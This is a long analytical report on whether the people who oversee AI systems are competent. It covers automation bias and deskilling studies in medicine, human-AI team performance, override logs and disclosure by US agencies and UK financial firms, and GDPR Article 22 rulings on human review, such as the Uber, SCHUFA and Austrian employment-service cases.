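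The professionals may also have understood the problem and decided that it wasn't their job to solve it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which better knowledge of AI would not change. They also asked for feedback on whether decisions had been correct and for guidance on when to override the AI, both of which an employer could provide.

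### Years of experience

There is better evidence for professional experience than for short courses. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues divided the radiologists into three levels of experience (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023).

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
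| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced readers differed by less than three points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. An employer who assessed these radiologists on ordinary cases, where the AI is usually right, would therefore have seen hardly any difference between them. The moderately experienced group did only five points better than the beginners on the wrong suggestions, so a rule requiring "some experience" might achieve very little.

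*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that these effects may differ in size in hospitals, since the AI was simulated. Real software also errs less often, which could make readers trust it more.

Most later studies also found that senior people resist wrong advice better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents at two levels of training made decisions about breast imaging. The more senior residents had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). If the juniors had shown the bias in half of their decisions, the seniors would have shown it in about 8%. With only 20 residents the estimate is shaky, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images.

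Junior staff can also gain the most when the AI is right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, cites Taiwanese research in which the most junior readers improved most. But in the study's own results, specialists in emergency medicine improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors evidently still missed things that the AI could find.

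None of these comparisons shows that experience itself causes the difference. Radiologists who are bad at the job may leave it, so the very experienced readers may have been better from the start. In hiring, the experiment by Wilson and colleagues found no significant benefit from experience. One possible reason is that a radiologist can later learn from a biopsy whether a mammogram reading was right, while a recruiter seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

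### Losing skill while using AI

Using AI might also erode the skill gained through experience. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

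In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

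If AI caused this, it matters for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will probably also notice fewer of the growths that the AI misses. The study did not measure that directly. There are several reasons to doubt the causal reading as well:

- **Workload.** Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.
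- **Different patients.** Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that it is unclear whether the centres had randomised all the later patients.
- **Chance.** The two centres with the highest initial rates fell the most, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by luck.

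In the second period, the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, even though the doctors had help. A heavier workload or a change in patients could explain why the rates with and without AI were both lower than the original. So could a loss of skill, if the AI made up for only part of it.

In a reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the work as hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

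A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, the first and last periods did not differ significantly.

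This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, and a fall to 23% would be almost as large as the Polish drop. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The studies also measured unaided performance under different conditions, since the Polish doctors were still switching between AI and no AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI, but that wouldn't help a hospital that uses it continuously.

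Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths can focus on other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this safe only if the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

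### Checking competence once

Even a possible loss of skill within three months is a problem for rules that check competence only when someone starts the job. A certificate issued before the hospital bought the AI reflects how the doctor worked without it. The American mammography rules require continuing practice, but a radiologist could apparently read the required number of examinations with AI running for all of them. Reactor operators are better protected against losing skill because they take an operating test every year.

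A hospital relying on routine statistics would be slow to detect such a decline in an individual doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by the same doctor before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI, so each set of 820 would take almost five years to collect. A hospital could detect the change across a whole department much sooner, or test individuals on recorded examinations with known growths.

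### Where AI improves clinicians' results

Overseers who sometimes follow bad advice may still do better with AI than without it. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, the trials may overstate that gain, because doctors in them who also used AI on other days may have become worse at working without it. In the second period of the Polish data alone, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

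The benefit also depends on who is using the AI. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026), a randomised trial, found that very experienced doctors did not detect more lesions with AI. Zhou's own hospital tried a system for three months, saw no significant improvement and stopped using it.

Results for diagnosis with language models are also mixed. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning compared with conventional resources. Since the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, deferring to it too much was not the main problem for those who had access. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions later studies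 with better results and suggests that training in AI literacy or a more collaborative way of working may strengthen the benefit.

A good course has to balance teaching overseers to reject the AI's output when it is wrong against teaching them to accept it when it is right.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

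People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse on average than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

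| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the highest accuracy a person and an AI could reach together if they always chose the right answer when either had it. For the hotel reviews, this is 1 − (0.27 × 0.45), or about 88%. People who judged birds came close to this limit. People who judged reviews overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain both results.

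Explanations of the AI's output and displays of its confidence made no significant difference on average, although researchers have studied both extensively. The type of participant made no significant difference either. The result depended on how good people were compared with the AI. This matters for competence rules because an overseer who is competent when an organisation buys a system can do more harm than good after three updates, even if the overseer's own ability hasn't declined.

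The experiments varied greatly, and many used tasks researchers chose for convenience. They also predate current language models, which are much stronger. As AI improves, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel review task.

However, an overseer may be worth having even if they lower average accuracy, for example by wrongly rejecting ten sound insulin doses but stopping one fatal dose. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing people using AI with people working alone can make sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But a regulator who relies on this argument should check whether overseers do catch the fatal errors.

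### Committing to an answer first, and practising on errors

Besides training overseers, employers can change how overseers work with the AI. An overseer who has to record an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt the AI's answer, and has their own to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people and found that they reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't, and the second group may include the overseers who most need help.

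Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's output also produces useful records. Suppose the manager in the hiring case judges 100 applicants, gets 80 right, and then sees the AI's scores. If the manager changes eight wrong answers to right ones and five right answers to wrong ones, the total rises to 83, but the records show that the AI's errors led the manager to abandon five correct answers. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording decisions this way.

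It also describes an experiment that shows why the total isn't enough. Twenty operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and decided who needed a biopsy. They were right 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 69.2% afterwards. They may have ignored the AI, or its advice may have led them to change as many decisions from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, so in this job an overseer's manual skill affects how many errors there are to catch.

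A natural next step is to have overseers practice on deliberate errors and get feedback. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes running simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations and having users make their own assessment first. These proposals are reasonable and closer to the overseer's job than a lecture is, but they need testing. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammogram study, reports in *AI bias may impair accuracy* that Dratsch has suggested teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

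### Which parts of competence respond to training

Training in the task itself probably does most to help overseers catch errors. The very experienced radiologists and the senior residents resisted wrong advice better than their juniors, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people add most where they are good at the task themselves. This kind of training takes years, and its effects may last only with regular practice without AI.

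Knowledge of the system is quick to teach. A manager can learn in ten minutes that bad audio lowers a score, but is less certain to act on it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their AI used gender, and its advice still swayed them. Specific knowledge, such as "check the transcript when the audio is poor", may work better than a general warning like "this system may discriminate", because it gives the manager something to do.

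The evidence that a short course helps is weakest for resistance to automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan took one and still lost 14 points. Having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's looks more promising than telling them about the bias. Training can't give overseers authority or time, and no course would have changed the professionals' loyalty to their employers' interests.

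A regulator could measure what a course adds with a fairly small trial. Suppose untrained overseers catch half of the errors and the course is meant to raise this to 70%. If each person faces ten seeded errors, and the correlation between one person's results on different errors is 0.2, the trial would need about 26 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The total of 52 is eight more than took part in the trial in Pakistan. The trial should also count false alarms.

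## How organisations meet the requirements in practice

Few rules make an employer test its overseers, so most of the evidence that they are competent is paperwork. If an authority asked the retailer to justify its choice of hiring manager, the retailer might hand over these documents:

| Document | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role description | The manager may set a score aside | Whether the manager has the time and nerve to do it |
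| Training module and completion record | What the retailer taught, and that the manager finished the course | Whether the manager would catch a garbled transcript |
| Quiz result | The manager knew that day that bad audio lowers scores | Whether the manager notices bad audio in a real interview |
| Override log | The manager rejected certain scores | Whether those rejections were right, and how many wrong scores the manager accepted |
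| Escalation route | The manager has someone to tell about a fault | Whether anybody recognises the fault or acts on the report |
| Committee minutes | Senior staff discussed the system | Whether they understood it |

A quiz comes closest to testing the manager, but it leaves out the hard part, which is noticing the problem. The question "What does poor audio do to the score?" prompts the manager to think about the audio, but nothing does so in a real interview.

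An accurate description of a human overseer's role does not guarantee that the oversight protects anyone. According to a Dutch algorithm register, Avola, software that advises caseworkers on benefits, makes no decisions automatically and a caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which this arrangement fails. A citizen's official record is out of date, a possibility that ombudsman staff had raised, and Avola therefore recommends refusing benefits. A caseworker who thinks Avola simply applies the law may approve the refusal without checking the data. The register entry would still be accurate, because the caseworker would have made the final decision.

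An override log is better evidence because it records actual decisions, though its value depends on what else it contains. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, Thokozile Phiri describes a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but perhaps not what was on the screen or which version of the model was running. Another contributor, Royce Priem, adds that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts unless the software captured them at the time. Phiri has developed a framework for keeping such records, so has an interest in the matter, but the point applies to the retailer too. A log entry reading "score of 41 rejected" would be much better evidence if it also recorded how much of the video the manager had watched.

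Timestamps can show that oversight was inadequate more easily than they can show it was adequate. If a manager signed off 300 applicants in a seven-hour day, each took 84 seconds on average, so the manager can't have watched all the applicants' 20-minute videos. If each took 25 minutes, the manager had time to watch the videos but may not have done so. Patients suing American insurers over bulk denials have relied on similar arithmetic.

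### The Commission's collection of training practices

By the time the AI literacy duty took effect on 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Office had collected examples of training from organisations that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge. It published them in the European Commission's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025). According to the Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*, a later version has more than 40 examples, including formal training, workshops, awareness events and peer learning.

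Two of the entries come from the insurers Generali and Gjensidige. *EU AI Act AI Literacy Practices in insurance* describes Generali's as a global programme, set up in 2019 as part of a wider effort to improve digital skills, with a component called WeLearn. The programme predates the AI Act by several years, so Generali evidently didn't create it just to satisfy the law. Gjensidige shared its uses of AI and its training initiatives. Both entries describe teaching, which doesn't measure ability.

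The European Commission warns that copying a practice from the collection does not automatically create a presumption of compliance, and that publishing a practice does not mean it has been endorsed or evaluated. That is fair for a collection meant to spread ideas about general AI literacy, a duty the EU has since softened. But a retailer could copy a popular course without anyone having checked whether it works.

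### What American agencies disclose

US federal agencies have to publish more than most employers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an annual inventory of AI systems, with a multiple-choice question on whether the agency has established "sufficient and periodic training" for operators. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party count from OMB's data, covers 3,611 systems at 41 agencies. Agencies classed 445 of these systems as high-impact, and gave the following answers about them:

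| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Among the 127 high-impact systems with an answer about training, agencies had established it for 45, or 35%. Counting systems with no answer lowers the share to 10%, which is too harsh because OMB requires answers only for high-impact systems in full use. A blank may mean that a system is still in development or on trial. The number of blanks is almost the same for every safeguard, which suggests that agencies skipped the whole set of questions for the same systems.

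The 82 systems with training in progress are more worrying than the blanks. If agencies answered only for systems in full use, as OMB required, people were operating those 82 before the agencies had finished setting up the training. M-25-21 allowed this until 3 April 2026, and some agencies may have finished since.

Even "established" is weak evidence, because each agency decides whether its own training is sufficient. The inventory has no field for test results, the number of cases each person reviews or how often they override the system. It also has no direct question about human oversight, which M-25-21 requires. The closest question is about a fail-safe.

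Agencies also had to post a summary of each waiver on their websites by 3 April 2026. OMB's guidance doesn't call for a combined public total, so anyone counting the agencies that had waived operator training would have to check each website.

An agency can avoid these questions by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 active uses, the most of any agency according to Government Executive (2026), but classed only two as high-impact. The news site FedScoop called the low number of high-impact uses eyebrow-raising for an agency with a public health mission. Agencies across the government listed another 110 systems that were presumed high-impact but judged not to be on closer examination. Many of those decisions may be right, but FedScoop found that some agencies took much more elaborate steps than others to reach them.

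Outsiders can't easily check how organisations meet these requirements. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not completed their required assessments. It also quotes Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a think tank, who found it extremely hard to tell from the department's inventory how good the AI was or who was overseeing it.

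### Firms that only partly understand their AI

An overseer can't learn much about a system from an employer that doesn't understand it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of it and 34% said they had a "complete understanding". The firms rated themselves, so the 34% may be too high.

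The main reason was reliance on suppliers, which may keep their data and methods secret. Reliance was heaviest in human resources, where 65% of AI uses came from third parties, and in risk and compliance, at 64%. Overseeing software made by another company, as the retailer's hiring manager does, would therefore be common in finance.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, has more detail on suppliers. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24% had deep knowledge of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as most important, up from 35% in 2024. The two surveys had different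 respondents, so they can't show whether understanding has improved, but firms seem to be buying more of their important AI from third parties.

Even when a supplier's assurance is good evidence about its product, it is poor evidence of the overseer's competence, because a validator needs little skill to accept the supplier's test report. Some firms seem to recognise this problem, since 54% said that applying model risk principles to suppliers' models was a governance difficulty.

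Firms also write policies more often than they check systems. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their AI framework, but most firms reported at least three accountable people or bodies. Minutes from each of them could record that everyone had discussed a system, but not who was responsible for stopping it.

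### Overseers at work

Even very capable overseers take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers about overseeing software agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the result.

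The last step was difficult because agents' code is hard to review, so developers used test results as guarantees that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient, not perfect, oversight. It is a sensible way to save effort if the tests are good, but the paper also cites research on code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. A company's records might accurately show that an experienced developer approved such code after a successful test, even though the code doesn't work.

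Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the study sought out heavy users. Less experienced people probably find the job harder.

Participants in the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* often tried to check every item individually, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The paper also warns that long periods of monitoring can be monotonous and make little use of the expertise that qualified people for the role. Even an employer's best recruiter could therefore become worse at oversight over time as they grow bored.

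Many employers don't have such experts to assign. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of a risk-prediction tool in American child protection, describes a workforce with limited experience and high turnover that makes critical, urgent decisions, and suggests that many public agencies are in the same position. High turnover quickly makes training records outdated. If an agency trains everyone in January and steadily replaces a third of its staff over the year, its January record will still show 100% completion in December, when nearly a third of those at work will have missed the course.

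### What an override rate can show

The easiest figure to calculate from a log is the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject. If a fraction *e* of outputs is wrong, and the overseer has a hit rate of *h* and a false-alarm rate of *f*, then:

override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The log records only the total, so very different situations can produce the same rate, as with the benefits agency's fraud flags. In each row below, the overseer rejects 200 of 10,000 outputs, or 2%.

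| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good system, careful overseer | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| Poor system, inattentive overseer | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| Good system, overseer who rejects at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 196 |

An employer can tell these cases apart by having a specialist recheck the 200 overrides and 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs. Among the 300, the specialist would find, on average, less than one error in the first case, about 24 in the second and six in the third.

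A high override rate is just as ambiguous. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, describes research in which judges followed the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool, the PSA, 70% of the time. Other studies found frequent overrides. A judge who departs from an algorithm's advice 30% of the time is not necessarily a vigilant overseer, because the judge's own decisions may be worse than the advice. Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing found that race was among the factors that predicted when judges would deviate from the algorithm, and that black defendants got longer sentences. But another study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, so overrides are not always mistakes.

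A judge who would have made the same decision anyway still counts as following the algorithm's recommendation, so agreement doesn't necessarily mean deference. In a laboratory study that the paper cites, people changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

### Why organisations find this difficult

One good excuse employers have for relying on paperwork is that nobody has told them clearly what else to produce. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that financial firms welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI-specific rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new uses of AI. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. According to the industry body TheCityUK, its members disagreed about how much guidance they wanted. Some asked for illustrative scenarios, while others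 wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

Outside finance, many organisations lack both a standard and a method. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Its study drew on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. These organisations might keep training certificates because they don't know what better evidence would be.

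Time matters too. At ten minutes per output, the 500 rechecks described above would take about 83 hours, which is reasonable for a system that affects 10,000 people. A company with 200 applicants a year could recheck every decision in 33 hours, but at an error rate of 2% there would be only about four wrong scores, too few to show much about the manager.

Cautious risk teams and traditional model validation methods are slowing the use of AI, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers discussions with firms. Some of this delay may be needless, for example if validators apply a method designed for credit models to a chatbot, but some is probably just the time that proper validation takes.

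Finally, managers' training goes out of date as the systems change. *Agents of Change* (2026), from techUK, a trade body whose members include technology suppliers, lists behavioural drift and human oversight at scale among the problems firms are still working on. Suppose a supplier updates its hiring software every three months, and the retailer retrains its managers once a year, just after an update. Their training then matches the software for only three months of the year. Quarterly courses would keep it current but cost four times as much. It would be cheaper to send managers a one-page note after each update with a few examples of the new version's mistakes, but the supplier would have to find those mistakes and be willing to share them.

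## Legal consequences when human review is not real

Often nobody examines an employer's or lender's oversight records until someone complains about losing a job or a loan. In Europe, such a complaint can be based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must also provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the outcome.

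Suppose the retailer's hiring manager clicks "reject" for every applicant who scores below 50, without opening a video. The manager nominally makes each decision, but guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities state that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes this passage. Under the guidelines, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

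Under Article 22, a review that adds nothing doesn't count as human review, so the retailer has made an automated decision, probably without the legal basis or safeguards it needed. A court or regulator decides this afterwards, from evidence about that particular decision process. Unlike Article 22, the AI Act will require the retailer to appoint a competent manager.

The guidelines don't define competence, but the Dutch draft covers it in some detail. It includes questions about whether reviewers have a basic knowledge of statistics, know how often the algorithm is wrong, can recognise a probable error and could make the decision without the algorithm. It suggests using a team if one person can't master both the subject and the algorithm. The regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on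 meaningful human intervention*. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that organisations commenting on the draft had asked whether the guidance would carry regulatory force, and that some had described certain algorithms as virtually impossible for reviewers to follow.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In the most relevant case, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Three of the drivers received no details of the allegations.

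Uber said that people had made these decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company explained that software looked for fraud using dozens of rules and two members of its operational risk team then decided. Under internal protocols, they had to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings. Both had to agree before closing an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the lower court's ruling.

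The appeal court overturned the part of the lower court's ruling that accepted Uber's defence, even though Uber's review system sounds good, with two reviewers, written rules and evidence from outside the software. It found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer.

The appeal court found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and it saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver between a temporary block and a final decision. The court therefore treated these three closures as solely automated, in breach of Article 22.

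The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him or her before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. An interview is decent evidence that somebody took part, but much weaker evidence that the interviewer could tell fraud from an innocent detour. The other three drivers' success also did not show that the Kraków team was bad at its job, because Uber may have had excellent fraud investigators and failed to document what they did.

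Reviewers mattered less in the Ola case. The drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. In 2021 the lower court found that Ola made some automated decisions about its drivers. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, believed this was the first such finding for workers under Article 22 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests for information from both companies (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). It also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information.

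According to the drivers' union, ADCU, Uber had to tell the drivers which factors had counted in its decisions and roughly how much each had counted. It didn't do so adequately for two of the drivers. In October 2023, a court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day (WageIndicator, *October 2023*, 2023), which amounts to 146 days of non-compliance.

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for automated account closures between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The closures included temporary ones for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*,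 Uber denies ever automating permanent closures and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The company has appealed.

The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4%, and the AI Act allows up to 3% for most breaches by deployers. The financial risk is therefore large, but the regulator found that nobody had reviewed the decisions, so other companies can't learn from the case how competent a reviewer has to be.

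The rule may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land (2026) points out that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text.

### When the reviewer relies on somebody else's score

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can apply even when a person at another company formally makes the decision. A bank had refused credit to a German consumer based on a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The consumer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision.

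The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2023) found this understandable because banks and other companies rely heavily on the scores without being able to check them. The authority also expected the ruling to apply to many AI systems.

If the retailer's managers follow the hiring software's scores almost automatically, the software firm could be the one making automated decisions about applicants. The firm would then have a reason to care whether its customers' managers can judge an interview. The AI Act gives it little reason to do so.

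The Court of Justice left national courts to establish how much a lender relies on a score, and German courts disagree about the proof required. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* contrasts several rulings. A court in Bayreuth presumed that a lender that pays for a score relies on it, unless SCHUFA proves otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Appeal courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific evidence that the score had determined the decision in question. In January 2026 the Bamberg appeal court also read Article 22 narrowly, limiting it to automated decisions that take direct legal effect without a third party exercising its own responsibility (OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026)).

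The evidence is hard to interpret, whichever side has to produce it. The German court that referred the case observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan, but a careful loan officer would refuse many of the same people without seeing the score. Suppose a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores, and its officers would have refused 950 of those 990 without seeing the scores. The scores then added 40 refusals, but nobody can calculate that number unless the officers assess some applications with the score hidden.

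### The Austrian case about job advisers

An Austrian case came closer to examining the reviewers themselves. The public employment service had developed a system that rated job seekers' chances of finding work, and its advisers used the rating when deciding what support to offer. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. A federal court lifted the ban, but in December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH, applied the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling and sent the case back. One issue was whether the advisers' guidelines and instructions would stop them from accepting the rating without question.

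Those instructions were fairly demanding. Advisers had to treat the system as a second opinion, discuss its rating with the job seeker and record any disagreement. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides on AI in public administration, lists training to avoid bias, a compulsory conversation with each job seeker and monitoring to detect routine acceptance of the rating.

In September 2025 the federal court found the system lawful and confirmed that advisers kept full authority over decisions, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working conditions. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the employment service had by then abandoned the project and deleted its data. The case offers a useful list of precautions, but nobody can now use the system's records to check whether advisers caught wrong ratings.

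Instructions and formal authority may not be enough, as Poland's experience shows. Its employment service used a similar profiling system from 2014 to 2019, and advisers were allowed to override it but rarely did. Heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidance often prevented them from overriding it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The Dutch draft adds that a handbook told advisers the system would record every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

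### Newer definitions in California, Britain and the EU

Recent laws try to say more precisely what a reviewer must contribute.

| | California's privacy regulations | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | EU Platform Work Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Know how to interpret and use the output | Not specified in the Act | Necessary competence and training |
| Activity | Analyse the output and other relevant information | "Meaningful human involvement" | Oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects |
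| Authority | Make or change the decision based on that analysis | Not specified in the Act | Override automated decisions |
| Protection from reprisals | None in the definition | None in the definition | Protection from dismissal and discipline |
| If the human role falls short | Rules on automated decisions apply | Safeguards for automated decisions apply | The platform breaches its oversight duty |

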